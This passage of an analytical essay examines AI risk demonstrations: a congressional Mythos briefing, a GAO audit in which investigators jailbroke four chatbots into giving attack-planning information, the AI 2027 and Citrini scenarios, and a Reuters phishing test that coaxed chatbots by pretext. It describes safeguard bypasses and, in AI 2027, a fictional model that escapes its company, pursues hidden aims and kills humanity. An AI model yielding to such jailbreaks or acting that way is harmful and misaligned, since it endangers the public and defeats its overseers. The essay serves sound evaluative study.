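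An aide who attended told CyberScoop (*Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*) that members saw how the model could "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to such models so they could find and repair flaws before criminals or foreign governments exploited them. Another person in the room said that members of both parties were mostly concerned with keeping America's lead in AI, and that they asked whether the government was already using Mythos.

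So a demonstration of a dangerous ability made at least some of its audience want the government to have the model. This suited Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some of the Pentagon's intended uses of Claude. It is a better example of a warning that also promotes a product than most that the company's critics cite. But the aide could well be right. If a model can find flaws that attackers will soon be able to find too, the people who defend government computers should have it early, even if a company profits from that.

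Several of the people best placed to follow up weren't there. Ogles, who was planning a hearing on Mythos, had a scheduling conflict, and the top Democrats on his subcommittee and on the full committee couldn't attend either.

### How the kidnapping answer changed

At the session on 22 April, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one of the models how to kidnap a member of Congress. He told reporters that it "spit out an answer in under three seconds". Battafarano repeats the remark. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste* repeats it in Romanian and also makes clear that the models at the briefing no longer had their safeguards.

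Two months later Garbarino spoke to Punchbowl News, which covers Congress. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) retold the interview on 26 June. Punchbowl, as Raw Story quotes it, attributes the kidnapping plan to "one unspecified model" and says it took 30 seconds. Raw Story nevertheless introduces the plan as one of the "far more nefarious uses" that Anthropic demonstrated for its latest technology. Nine weeks earlier, the reported time was three seconds and no company was named.

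Garbarino may have seen a second kidnapping plan at another session, but it seems more likely that there was only one. The aide's account of Anthropic's session mentions only software, and the sentence Raw Story quotes doesn't connect the plan with Anthropic. The extra 27 seconds could have come from Garbarino's memory or Punchbowl's paraphrase, but Raw Story itself seems to have added the attribution to Anthropic.

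The time a language model takes to write a plan hardly matters, because a useless plan appears just as fast as a good one. Language models write quickly, and their speed depends mostly on the computer and the length of the answer. Politicians mention the time because it is vivid and, unlike the plan's quality, could be judged by anyone in the room.

It matters a great deal who made the model. In April's version, someone has removed a model's refusals, and the worry is that anybody could get hold of one like it. In Raw Story's version, a leading company's newest model plans kidnappings while the company's staff look on. Readers of the first version might want controls on downloadable models, while readers of the second would probably want controls on Anthropic, which was already keeping the model from the public.

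Raw Story also quotes Garbarino on what he saw Mythos do. He said Anthropic had instructed Mythos to find a weakness in a bank's systems and drain the accounts, "and then it went and did it". Mythos could also repair the flaw. The bank was presumably simulated, since a company is unlikely to take money from a real one in a demonstration for Congress, but the article doesn't say so and refers to the model's apparent ability to drain bank accounts. Success against a simulated bank, like success against the simulated network in the British tests of Mythos, is weak evidence that the model could do the same to a real bank whose staff are watching for attacks. Garbarino thought that 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on, and constituents who relied on accounts like this one can't have understood much more.

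### The GAO audit

NCITE's demonstration used models without their safeguards, but most people use models that still have them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of these: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and did not tell the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the work. The report is called *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). It is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

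MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web-traffic data. GAO then randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about mass casualties from an explosive device and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) says the tests took place in April and that the investigators tested each platform only once.

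Each of the four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four with well-known techniques and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the information covered targets, timing and methods. Like NCITE, GAO withheld details that would help an imitator, including the prompts and how the investigators bypassed the safeguards. It also did not disclose which platform had produced which plan.

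Unlike the presenters in April, GAO had outside experts check the answers. Its investigators also visited sites, and the commander of a big-city bomb squad confirmed that the devices would detonate. GAO called the plans "largely viable" and said that success in a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms provided.

The investigators also found mistakes. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and a date chosen for an event that was not taking place. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*) that both explosives plans were completely "free of hallucinations", or invented facts. But the wrong date probably came from one of those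 plans, because only two of the four platforms gave exact dates, and ABC News says that both explosives plans included them.

Most headlines left out how much the investigators contributed. According to the CBS News headline, the platforms planned an attack "when asked to", but the investigators had to get past refusals first. MeriTalk reports that the investigators also assembled the plans themselves, using the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. MeriTalk's headline, which says the platforms helped plan attacks, is less dramatic and closer to what happened.

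Four tests cannot show how often such attempts would succeed. If a determined tester had only a 50% chance of getting usable information from a platform, four successes out of four would still happen one time in sixteen. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not rank the platforms. But GAO wanted to know only whether someone could get this information from products on general sale, and one success is enough to show that.

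### What the companies replied

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT. They are right, as GAO ran the tests seven months before the results became public. But companies could make the same reply to almost any careful audit, because checking the results takes months and they release new models in the meantime. The reply would carry more weight if GAO had repeated the tests on the new models.

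OpenAI did something similar itself by replaying the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that OpenAI found three of the original responses had broken its policies, and that the new model refused the requests that led to them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old requests is also an easier test than a fresh one, because a real tester who is refused tries something else.

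Even a failure rate below 1%, as with three bad responses out of 325, can be enough for an attacker, who needs only a few useful answers and can ignore the rest. He can also use harmless answers, since several of them may add up to something that the model would have refused to write in one go. A company measures the share of requests that its model handles properly, and one of the companies had argued on that basis to GAO. Of more than 300 prompts, a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were steered towards something safer. Walsh said that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that his investigators had still got what they were after.

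OpenAI's better objection was that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO referred OpenAI to the methodology and replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that could be used in an attack. Both statements can be true, but readers still can't tell how much of a plan came from a platform.

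Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could extract harmful content from an AI system, but it said it could not verify GAO's findings. Its letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, asked for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Secrecy can also keep engineers from fixing the fault. According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. That is a sensible compromise, though Anthropic evidently wanted more detail.

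Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not measured uplift, because it had no comparison group working without AI.

### What a plan on paper proves

GAO partly conceded the point in its report, writing that the details the platforms provided "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. But it added that plans that could have taken weeks or months had taken hours, and that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily have found.

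These are claims about uplift, and GAO did not test them. When Anthropic raised the matter, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate by experienced investigators. It may be right, since a chatbot can save a good deal of searching, but GAO could have checked it by giving a second team the same task and a search engine. Hassan and the newspapers repeated the claim about planning speed more than any other part of the report.

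Saving an attacker time could be dangerous even if every fact is already public, because someone who plans for months has more chances to lose interest, confide in a friend or attract police attention. But an attacker needs more than a plan. Suppose he must find a workable plan, get the materials and carry out the attack without being stopped, and his chances at these steps, each given success at the one before, are *p*, *m* and *c*. His overall chance of success is *p* × *m* × *c*. A chatbot that only supplies a perfect plan raises *p* to 1 without changing *m* or *c*, so it multiplies his overall chance by at most 1/*p*.

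If half of would-be attackers could already find a workable plan online, the chatbot could at most double the number who succeed, and if nine in ten could, it could add at most about 11%. These figures are illustrative, and a chatbot might also give advice on the later steps or encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. But the formula shows why GAO's remark about novelty matters so much. The more of the plan a person could have found anyway, the closer *p* is to 1 and the less the chatbot can add.

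Real cases give mixed evidence. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. These cases show that some killers consult chatbots, but not that they would have failed without one, since mass shootings were common in the United States long before chatbots. ABC News also reports Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, which illustrates that building a missile requires more than advice.

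The best evidence on uplift comes from biology, the subject of CivAI's demonstration. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. They worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together simulate some of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

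A legislator who had seen CivAI's app might have expected the AI group to do far better. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when something has gone wrong, which probably explains part of the result. A model can describe a procedure correctly to someone who then does it badly, and a demonstration on a laptop cannot show this.

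The trial doesn't prove that AI gives no uplift. Its percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so one lucky or clumsy participant could have changed the order. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. At the favourable end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. The participants with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results fit a modest benefit better than a large one, but they don't rule out a large benefit or none.

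The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025, and developers had released considerably stronger ones by the time GAO published its report. The participants were novices, so the result is little guide to what a trained biologist could do with the same help. It is also hard to apply to the GAO scenarios. Virology is difficult manual work, while some attacks on people or equipment require much less skill, so planning might be a larger part of the difficulty.

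Hong and colleagues therefore answered a different question from GAO, and the two results are compatible. GAO showed that people who worked at it could get past the safeguards on four commercial products. The trial suggests that novices may still be unable to do the difficult thing an AI describes to them. GAO's audit is more useful to a legislator deciding whether the companies keep their promises about safeguards. Trials like Hong's, with newer models, more participants and a wider range of harmless tasks, would be more useful for estimating how many more attacks to expect.

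### What Congress planned to do

Hassan was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in January 2027, after the Democrats won control of the Senate. She announced that one of the committee's first hearings would be on AI safety and said that "the AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical". The audit supports her on the safeguards. It does not support her prediction that a major AI-assisted attack is inevitable unless Congress acts, because GAO did not study how many people want to carry out such an attack or how often they succeed.

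GAO reports usually end with recommendations to government agencies. This one had none because it dealt with private products, and Walsh said that what to do next was "almost a society or a civilization question". Asked about prevention in GAO's own video, he brought up *The Terminator* and said, "Man, I don't know." According to Witte's account of fear appeals, messages that describe a serious threat but suggest no remedy are the most likely to make people give up. Senators, however, have the power to act. Walsh had also weighed the risks of publishing. He told Cybernews that there was "rigorous internal debate" at GAO about releasing the work, but he thought that keeping quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

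Hassan proposed stronger safeguards before companies release a model, regular updates afterwards, and a duty to report illegal activity to the police. The audit is somewhat relevant to the last proposal. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

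## Written scenarios: AI 2027 (2025) and The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis (2026)

Readers cannot test the AI systems described in a scenario because nobody has built them, whereas GAO's investigators tested products that anybody could use.

Two scenarios have reached very large audiences. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, follows an invented AI company whose software could wipe out humanity. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, from February 2026, is an invented memo about an economic collapse, and share prices fell the day after it came out. Both are fiction, like *Slaughterbots*, but they contain dates and numbers. *AI 2027* is described by its writers as a forecast, while the memo explicitly states that it is not one.

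### How AI 2027 came about

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI's future that proved accurate enough to earn him a reputation as a forecaster. He described how he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, published on jasmi.news as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The scenario took five people more than half a year, compared with about two months of half-time work for his 2021 post.

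The AI 2027 team worked forward one period at a time from the end of 2024. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, the AI systems in the story start to do much of the research that improves AI, and past trends are a poor guide to that. So the team periodically ran war games, in which people act out what governments and companies might do next.

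In one game, somebody suggested using AI to build a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty. A president could also test his own staff for loyalty, and in this game that led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't thought of any of this before the game.

More than 100 people, including congressional staff and researchers at Washington think tanks, commented on a draft of AI 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining. The authors published supplements with their models of when AI would reach certain abilities and how fast it would improve afterwards.

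The AI 2027 team built detailed forecasts of computing power, but for politics they mostly asked people in Washington and picked the best guess. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, and they changed the story when it didn't. In the published version JD Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, though Kokotajlo says readers shouldn't make much of that. The story describes the election and the growth of data centres in the same matter-of-fact tone, so a reader can't easily tell which parts are based on months of work.

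### What happens in it

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The story advances several months at a time until January 2027, then month by month. Manuel, who reposted the first half on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, called it the most well-researched report on a scenario of this kind.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a burrito but often bungle the job |
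| Early 2026 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50% |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI companies' research |
| Late 2026 | Junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain holds back a new model, Agent-2, which could copy itself and survive outside the company |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2 |

During 2027, OpenBrain's models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at everything. Then the company's staff catch a later model, Agent-4, pursuing its own aims, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restrains Agent-4 and humanity survives.

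One reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 lets this happen, since it could presumably see that its makers suspected it. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which the AI Futures Project posted a few weeks after the scenario was published, gives Kokotajlo's answer. He called the objection good but said he had already considered it and decided not to change the story. He suggested, for example, that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research and poor at corporate politics, which is possible but is also how a novelist would defend a plot.

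### Forecast or fiction?

Kokotajlo distinguishes scenario forecasts from fiction by the writer's aim. He says most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, which makes it dangerous to learn from, while a scenario forecast is an attempt to guess what will happen. He first noticed the difference at a writing workshop some years earlier, where some participants wrote dated timelines and others wrote about a day in the life of someone with an AI husband.

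*AI 2027* does quite well at exposing its authors to being proved wrong, which readers can check even though they can't inspect a writer's intentions. The authors gave dates, published their models and invited sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit will win $100 if *AI 2027* proves less accurate than the 2021 post, and will owe $800 if it doesn't. The sums are small, but few people who make public claims about AI accept such bets.

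Jasmi.news reports that other critics called the scenario advocacy presented as a forecast. They said its authors used their credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hid how much people can still do about it. Kokotajlo denies that he set out to prove everyone will die. But his team was also working on policy recommendations and planned to illustrate them with a new branch of the same scenario.

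I think the charge is half right.

This scenario can be an honest guess and still work as advocacy, because its authors chose to turn this guess, rather than a duller one, into a gripping story. But readers who reject the forecast still have to show where it goes wrong, whatever its authors hoped to achieve.

Kokotajlo worries more that AI companies might show the scenario to investors to raise money, or cite the race with China it depicts as a reason to cut corners on safety. He says this keeps him up at night a bit, though he thinks the companies would find other excuses without him. His worry resembles Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype, except that Kokotajlo believes the claims he is spreading.

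Within weeks of AI 2027's publication, the AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 viewers of one interview. A YouTube adaptation drew millions of views. Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the story, in which the vice president wins the 2028 election.

### The year in the title

The authors' median dates, which they think AI is as likely to beat as to miss, were all later than 2027. They explain that 2027 was closer to the mode, the single most likely time.

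A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step can leave out shocks that would delay AI, even when at least one such shock is likely. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. The scenario would include none of them, because each is unlikely. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

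This explanation is sound, but the title doesn't convey it. Someone who hears of "AI 2027" will assume that its authors expect the crisis in 2027. The text adds to the confusion by calling the progress it describes over that year "roughly our median guess", though this may refer to how fast AI improves once the process starts. AI 2027 adds that this progress could be up to five times faster or slower. Kokotajlo accepts that people sometimes mistake the scenario for a confident prediction.

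### The model behind the dates

One supplement estimates when AI could take over the coding at an AI company. It starts from the length of task that AI can usually complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It puts this length at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumes that it would double in four and a half months. It gives much of its weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

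The forecast depends mostly on that assumption. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65), so even infinitely many add up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, AI becomes able to do tasks of any length in less than four years, and the starting point hardly matters. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 13 doublings, or 34 months, to reach tasks that would take a person a working year. Starting from 15 billionths of a second would add 36 doublings but only about 11 months.

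Peter Johnson, a critic to whom the AI Futures Project replied, made the point by saying that even "a sloth with an abacus" would get there within a few years. The project admitted that its quick-and-dirty method for this part doesn't work for arbitrary starting points. It still thought that progress might be accelerating like this, and said it had relied more on a second model, which estimates the gaps between doing well on tests and doing the job.

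Their reply is reasonable about sloths, but they don't explain why the figure should be 10% rather than 5% or zero, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. Another critic, titotal, argued that errors in the model gave readers a dangerous illusion of certainty. The criticism shows that the dates depend more on the authors' judgement than the graphs suggest, though it doesn't show that the dates are wrong.

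Steve Newman objected to a later stage of AI 2027. The scenario estimates that reaching full superintelligence would take human researchers about a hundred years, but only about one year with AI doing the research. Newman argued that nearly every part of the work would have to speed up for that to happen. If just 1% of it had to go at the old pace, that part alone would take a year, so the whole could never go more than 100 times faster.

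The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that once AI is better than the best humans at every research task, human work will no longer slow research down. Computing power still could, since researchers have to run experiments on chips. He thinks much better judgement about which experiments to run might get over 100 times more out of the same chips. Nobody has seen a researcher that good, so both sides are guessing about this, and much of the scenario depends on it.

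### How likely is a detailed story?

A reader who finds each step of the scenario convincing still has reason to doubt the whole. If seven steps each have an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all seven happen is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, because detail makes it easier to picture. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment on attendees of a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high.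 A break after an invasion can't be likelier than a break for any reason, but the invasion made the break more believable by supplying a motive.

*AI 2027* supplies a great many motives. Kokotajlo doesn't dispute the arithmetic, and calls the probability of exactly this scenario "extremely small".

A defender of the scenario could reply that the steps are correlated, since fast AI progress would make most of them more likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance of fast progress, and each step has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 35% chance if it isn't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of the whole path rises to about 52%. This is a good reply to a critic who multiplies the separate chances of each step. It doesn't apply to the 21% above, because the chances used there already take account of the earlier steps and so include the correlation.

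Kokotajlo answers that events will probably resemble the scenario in broad outline, even if they don't follow its exact path. One scenario can then represent many others that lead to the same outcome. If thirty different stories each have a 2% chance and all end in an AI company losing control, the chance of that outcome is 60%. But a reader of one story can't tell how many others end the same way. Kokotajlo wants more people to write scenarios for this reason, and his team held a contest. It drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance.

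### How the authors graded it

The authors have since compared the story with events and judged that 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later put the figure at "more like 75%". The story covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. Its events would take until about the middle of 2029 at 65% of the pace, and until the end of 2028 at 75%.

They also pushed back their own dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and by November 2025 he was saying around 2030.

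A result of 65% is respectable for a forecast this specific, and it should make anyone who dismissed AI 2027 as science fiction a little uncomfortable. But its authors graded their own forecast, and 2025 was the easy part. They had said that the story up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, so a good score on predictions about agents that order burritos is weak evidence about whether AI will do a century of research in a year.

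Events similar to some scenes in AI 2027 happened earlier than they do in the story. OpenBrain holds back a dangerous model in January 2027, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the story, officials who see the model are most interested in using it for cyberwarfare, and the House members who saw Mythos wanted to know whether the government was already using it. A long, detailed story will produce some striking matches, and people remember them better than the misses. Kulveit's bet should be a fairer test, because outsiders will judge it in 2028.

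### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research published the second scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, on Sunday 22 February 2026, with the subtitle "A Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". It involves no superintelligence and no killing. James van Geelen, who founded the investment research firm in 2023, wrote it with Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. The second sentence of the preface reads, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction."

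The memo itself, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is dated 30 June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. AI works so well that companies lay off white-collar workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. Those workers then spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and respond by replacing more workers. Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

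The trouble then spreads to finance. AI agents shop around so thoroughly that delivery apps and card companies lose their margins. Software firms default on loans, many of them held by life insurers. By 2028 people with excellent credit are struggling to pay mortgages that lenders approved on the assumption that they would keep their salaries.

The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis uses invented headlines throughout, credited to real news organisations such as Bloomberg, the Financial Times and Reuters. Many of the companies it shows in trouble are also real. It ends by reminding readers that it is still February 2026, that the loops have not begun, and that investors and society have time to prepare.

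### What moved the market

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. Bloomberg suggested in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The word "partly" matters because much else happened that day.

Two days earlier President Trump had raised his new tariffs from 10% to 15%. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press report on the day's trading, begins with the tariffs, then covers fears about AI, and never mentions Citrini. Individual shares also fell for separate reasons. The table combines Choe's figures with those in *Stock Market Update*, a bulletin for investors.

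| Company | Fall on 23 February | In the memo? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (US-traded shares) | 16.4% | No | Disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Claude can help modernise programs in COBOL, an old computer language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | New Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Worries about software firms and about withdrawals from another lender |
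| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | Fears that AI would reduce high earners' spending |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | The same fears |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | Heavy snow |

The fall in card companies' shares is the best evidence that the memo had an effect. No product launch or snowstorm explains why American Express fell so much further than the market, and the idea that laid-off professionals would stop using their cards comes directly from the memo. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* relays a CNBC report that people on trading floors were citing the memo. However, IBM and CrowdStrike, which the memo doesn't name, fell even further.

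The timing of the sell-off is only weak evidence of whether the memo or the tariffs caused it. Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization*, reported that the S&P 500 was down only 0.22% in premarket trading. Sosnick (2026) noted that the index opened about flat and rose briefly before AI fears took hold. This counts somewhat against the tariffs as the cause, since investors had known about them since Saturday, but investors could also have read the memo before the market opened, on Sunday.

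Investors were also nervous before the memo came out. On 12 February the index had dropped 1.6% in a sell-off of companies that AI might hurt, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That was more than it fell after the memo. Oninvest reports van Geelen's view that the memo set off investors who were already worried, which seems right. The memo probably caused much of the fall in payment companies and some of the fall in the index, though nobody can say how much.

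### The economists' replies

Economists were mostly scornful. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who called the memo "an interesting piece of science fiction" and said it violated basic accounting. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said it had a high "vibes to substance ratio".

In an example from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million its workers have lost, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million is left for the company's owners, its customers or the tax collector. The people who receive this money do spend on discretionary goods, although the memo jokes that machines spend nothing on them.

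In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman makes the general argument that disrupting one part of the economy need not reduce total demand, because if AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and other people can afford to buy more. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities went further in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Flight argued that the scenario requires labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their gains.

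Flight's version sets a stricter condition than the memo needs to meet. Demand would fall somewhat if owners merely saved more of each dollar than the workers who lost it, which is plausible. That fall would become a spiral only if each round of layoffs were at least as large as the last. If 100,000 layoffs cause another 50,000, those cause 25,000, and so on, the total approaches 200,000 and the layoffs taper off. The economists listed several things that would shrink the rounds. Flight expected the cost of computing to rise with demand until some workers were cheaper than AI again, and Salman Ahmed of Fidelity expected politicians to step in.

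Krugman allows one exception. The economy could shrink if the people and firms that lose from AI were so deep in debt that they had to cut spending sharply. He says there is no evidence for this and moves on, but the second half of the memo is about debt. It cites $13 trillion of mortgages and more than $2.5 trillion of private lending. Neither Krugman nor the memo shows whether borrowers would default on those debts.

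A milder scenario, in which AI makes the country richer and many workers poorer without causing a crash, holds up better against the rebuttals. Lichtenberg reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky brought up the "Engels' pause", a period in industrial Britain when output per head grew while wages stagnated. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) similarly accepted in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that people could lose their jobs to AI, but he thought a general economic collapse unlikely.

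### What the label did for readers

Readers disagreed about whether Citrini had been clear enough that its piece was a scenario. flyingpenguin's *Citrini AI Bear Porn is a Lesson in Helplessness* argues that the professional format, with its share tickers and Bloomberg-style headlines, outweighs the one-line disclaimer. Book and Film Globe's *The Sci Fi Short Story That Rocked Wall Street* argues, in effect, that the authors could hardly have been clearer, and that correcting their economics is like checking the birth rates in Swift's *A Modest Proposal*.

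Readers seem to have understood from the label that the scenario was invented. Newsquawk, a news service for traders, told its readers that the memo wasn't the firm's base case, and linked the day's falls to it in the same summary. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote that investors had reacted as if the article were "a news reel from the future", but they didn't have to believe it to sell. If the crisis would take 38% off the index, an investor who raises its probability by 2.6 percentage points should expect to lose another 1%, which is how much the market fell. Others may have sold because they expected more easily alarmed investors to sell next.

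Unlike viewers of *Slaughterbots*, investors also had very high efficacy in Witte's terms, since they could protect themselves from the threat in a few seconds by selling their shares.

The label was less useful for separating the invented facts from the real ones. Lichtenberg's article describes the memo as speculative fiction but then treats it as a claim that software and consulting jobs "are currently collapsing". He counters with a real 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over the year to early 2026. In the memo, the first layoffs begin in early 2026, but job postings don't collapse until that November and December, so his figure couldn't refute it in February.

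The memo also doesn't say how likely the crisis was. Something labeled "not a prediction" could have a one in five chance of happening or one in five thousand. Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on his viral AI doom scenario*, a summary of a later podcast, puts his estimate at 10–15%. That figure would have been far more useful to an investor than the disclaimer, and might well have been more alarming.

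Krugman and Thompson both compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which supposedly sent thousands of Americans into a panic even though the broadcaster had also identified it as drama. Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The comparison may therefore be more apt than either writer intended, since the 1% fall had several causes but blaming it on a work of fiction makes a better story.

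Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he would not have made the memo free if he had known how shares would react. He has less at stake than Kokotajlo if his scenario turns out to be wrong. If unemployment is 4% in June 2028, Citrini can point to the second sentence of its preface. Kokotajlo and his co-authors will have to pay their bets if *AI 2027* has not come true by the end of 2027.

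## Journalists who run the test themselves

Reporters who covered *AI 2027* or the Citrini memo could question the writers but had no AI system to examine. Chatbots are easier to investigate because anyone can open an account and try one. In 2019 a few reporters typed prompts into GPT-2 and printed the results. Since then journalists have run more ambitious tests, including one on more than a hundred elderly volunteers.

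### The Reuters phishing test

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away private information. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, which Carrier Management (2025) republished on 15 September, describes how reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) to write phishing emails aimed at elderly Americans. Grok wrote one as soon as a reporter asked, but warned against using it in real life. The other five mostly refused when the reporters made their purpose clear, but all five wrote the emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext.

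A chatbot could refuse a request in one chat and comply with the same request in the next. Grok refused to write an email asking old people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later. A reporter who had tried only once could have concluded either that Grok refuses such requests or that it complies with them.

Many newspaper tests of chatbots would have ended with a transcript, but Reuters also brought in Fred Heiding, a Harvard research fellow who studies phishing, to find out whether the emails worked on anyone. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) is the academic account and covers two experiments.

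In one test, they sent 40 requests of four kinds to each of six models and had another AI model judge the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one kind. One kind gave no hint of a crime, though, so a model that complied may have treated it as an ordinary message.

For the other experiment, which involved people, the reporters picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive from several dozen. Heiding left out Gemini because he had too few volunteers to test all six chatbots. The 108 volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They were unpaid and had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. This description was true but deliberately vague, because people who expect a phishing test will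 look out for it. A Harvard ethics committee approved the plan.

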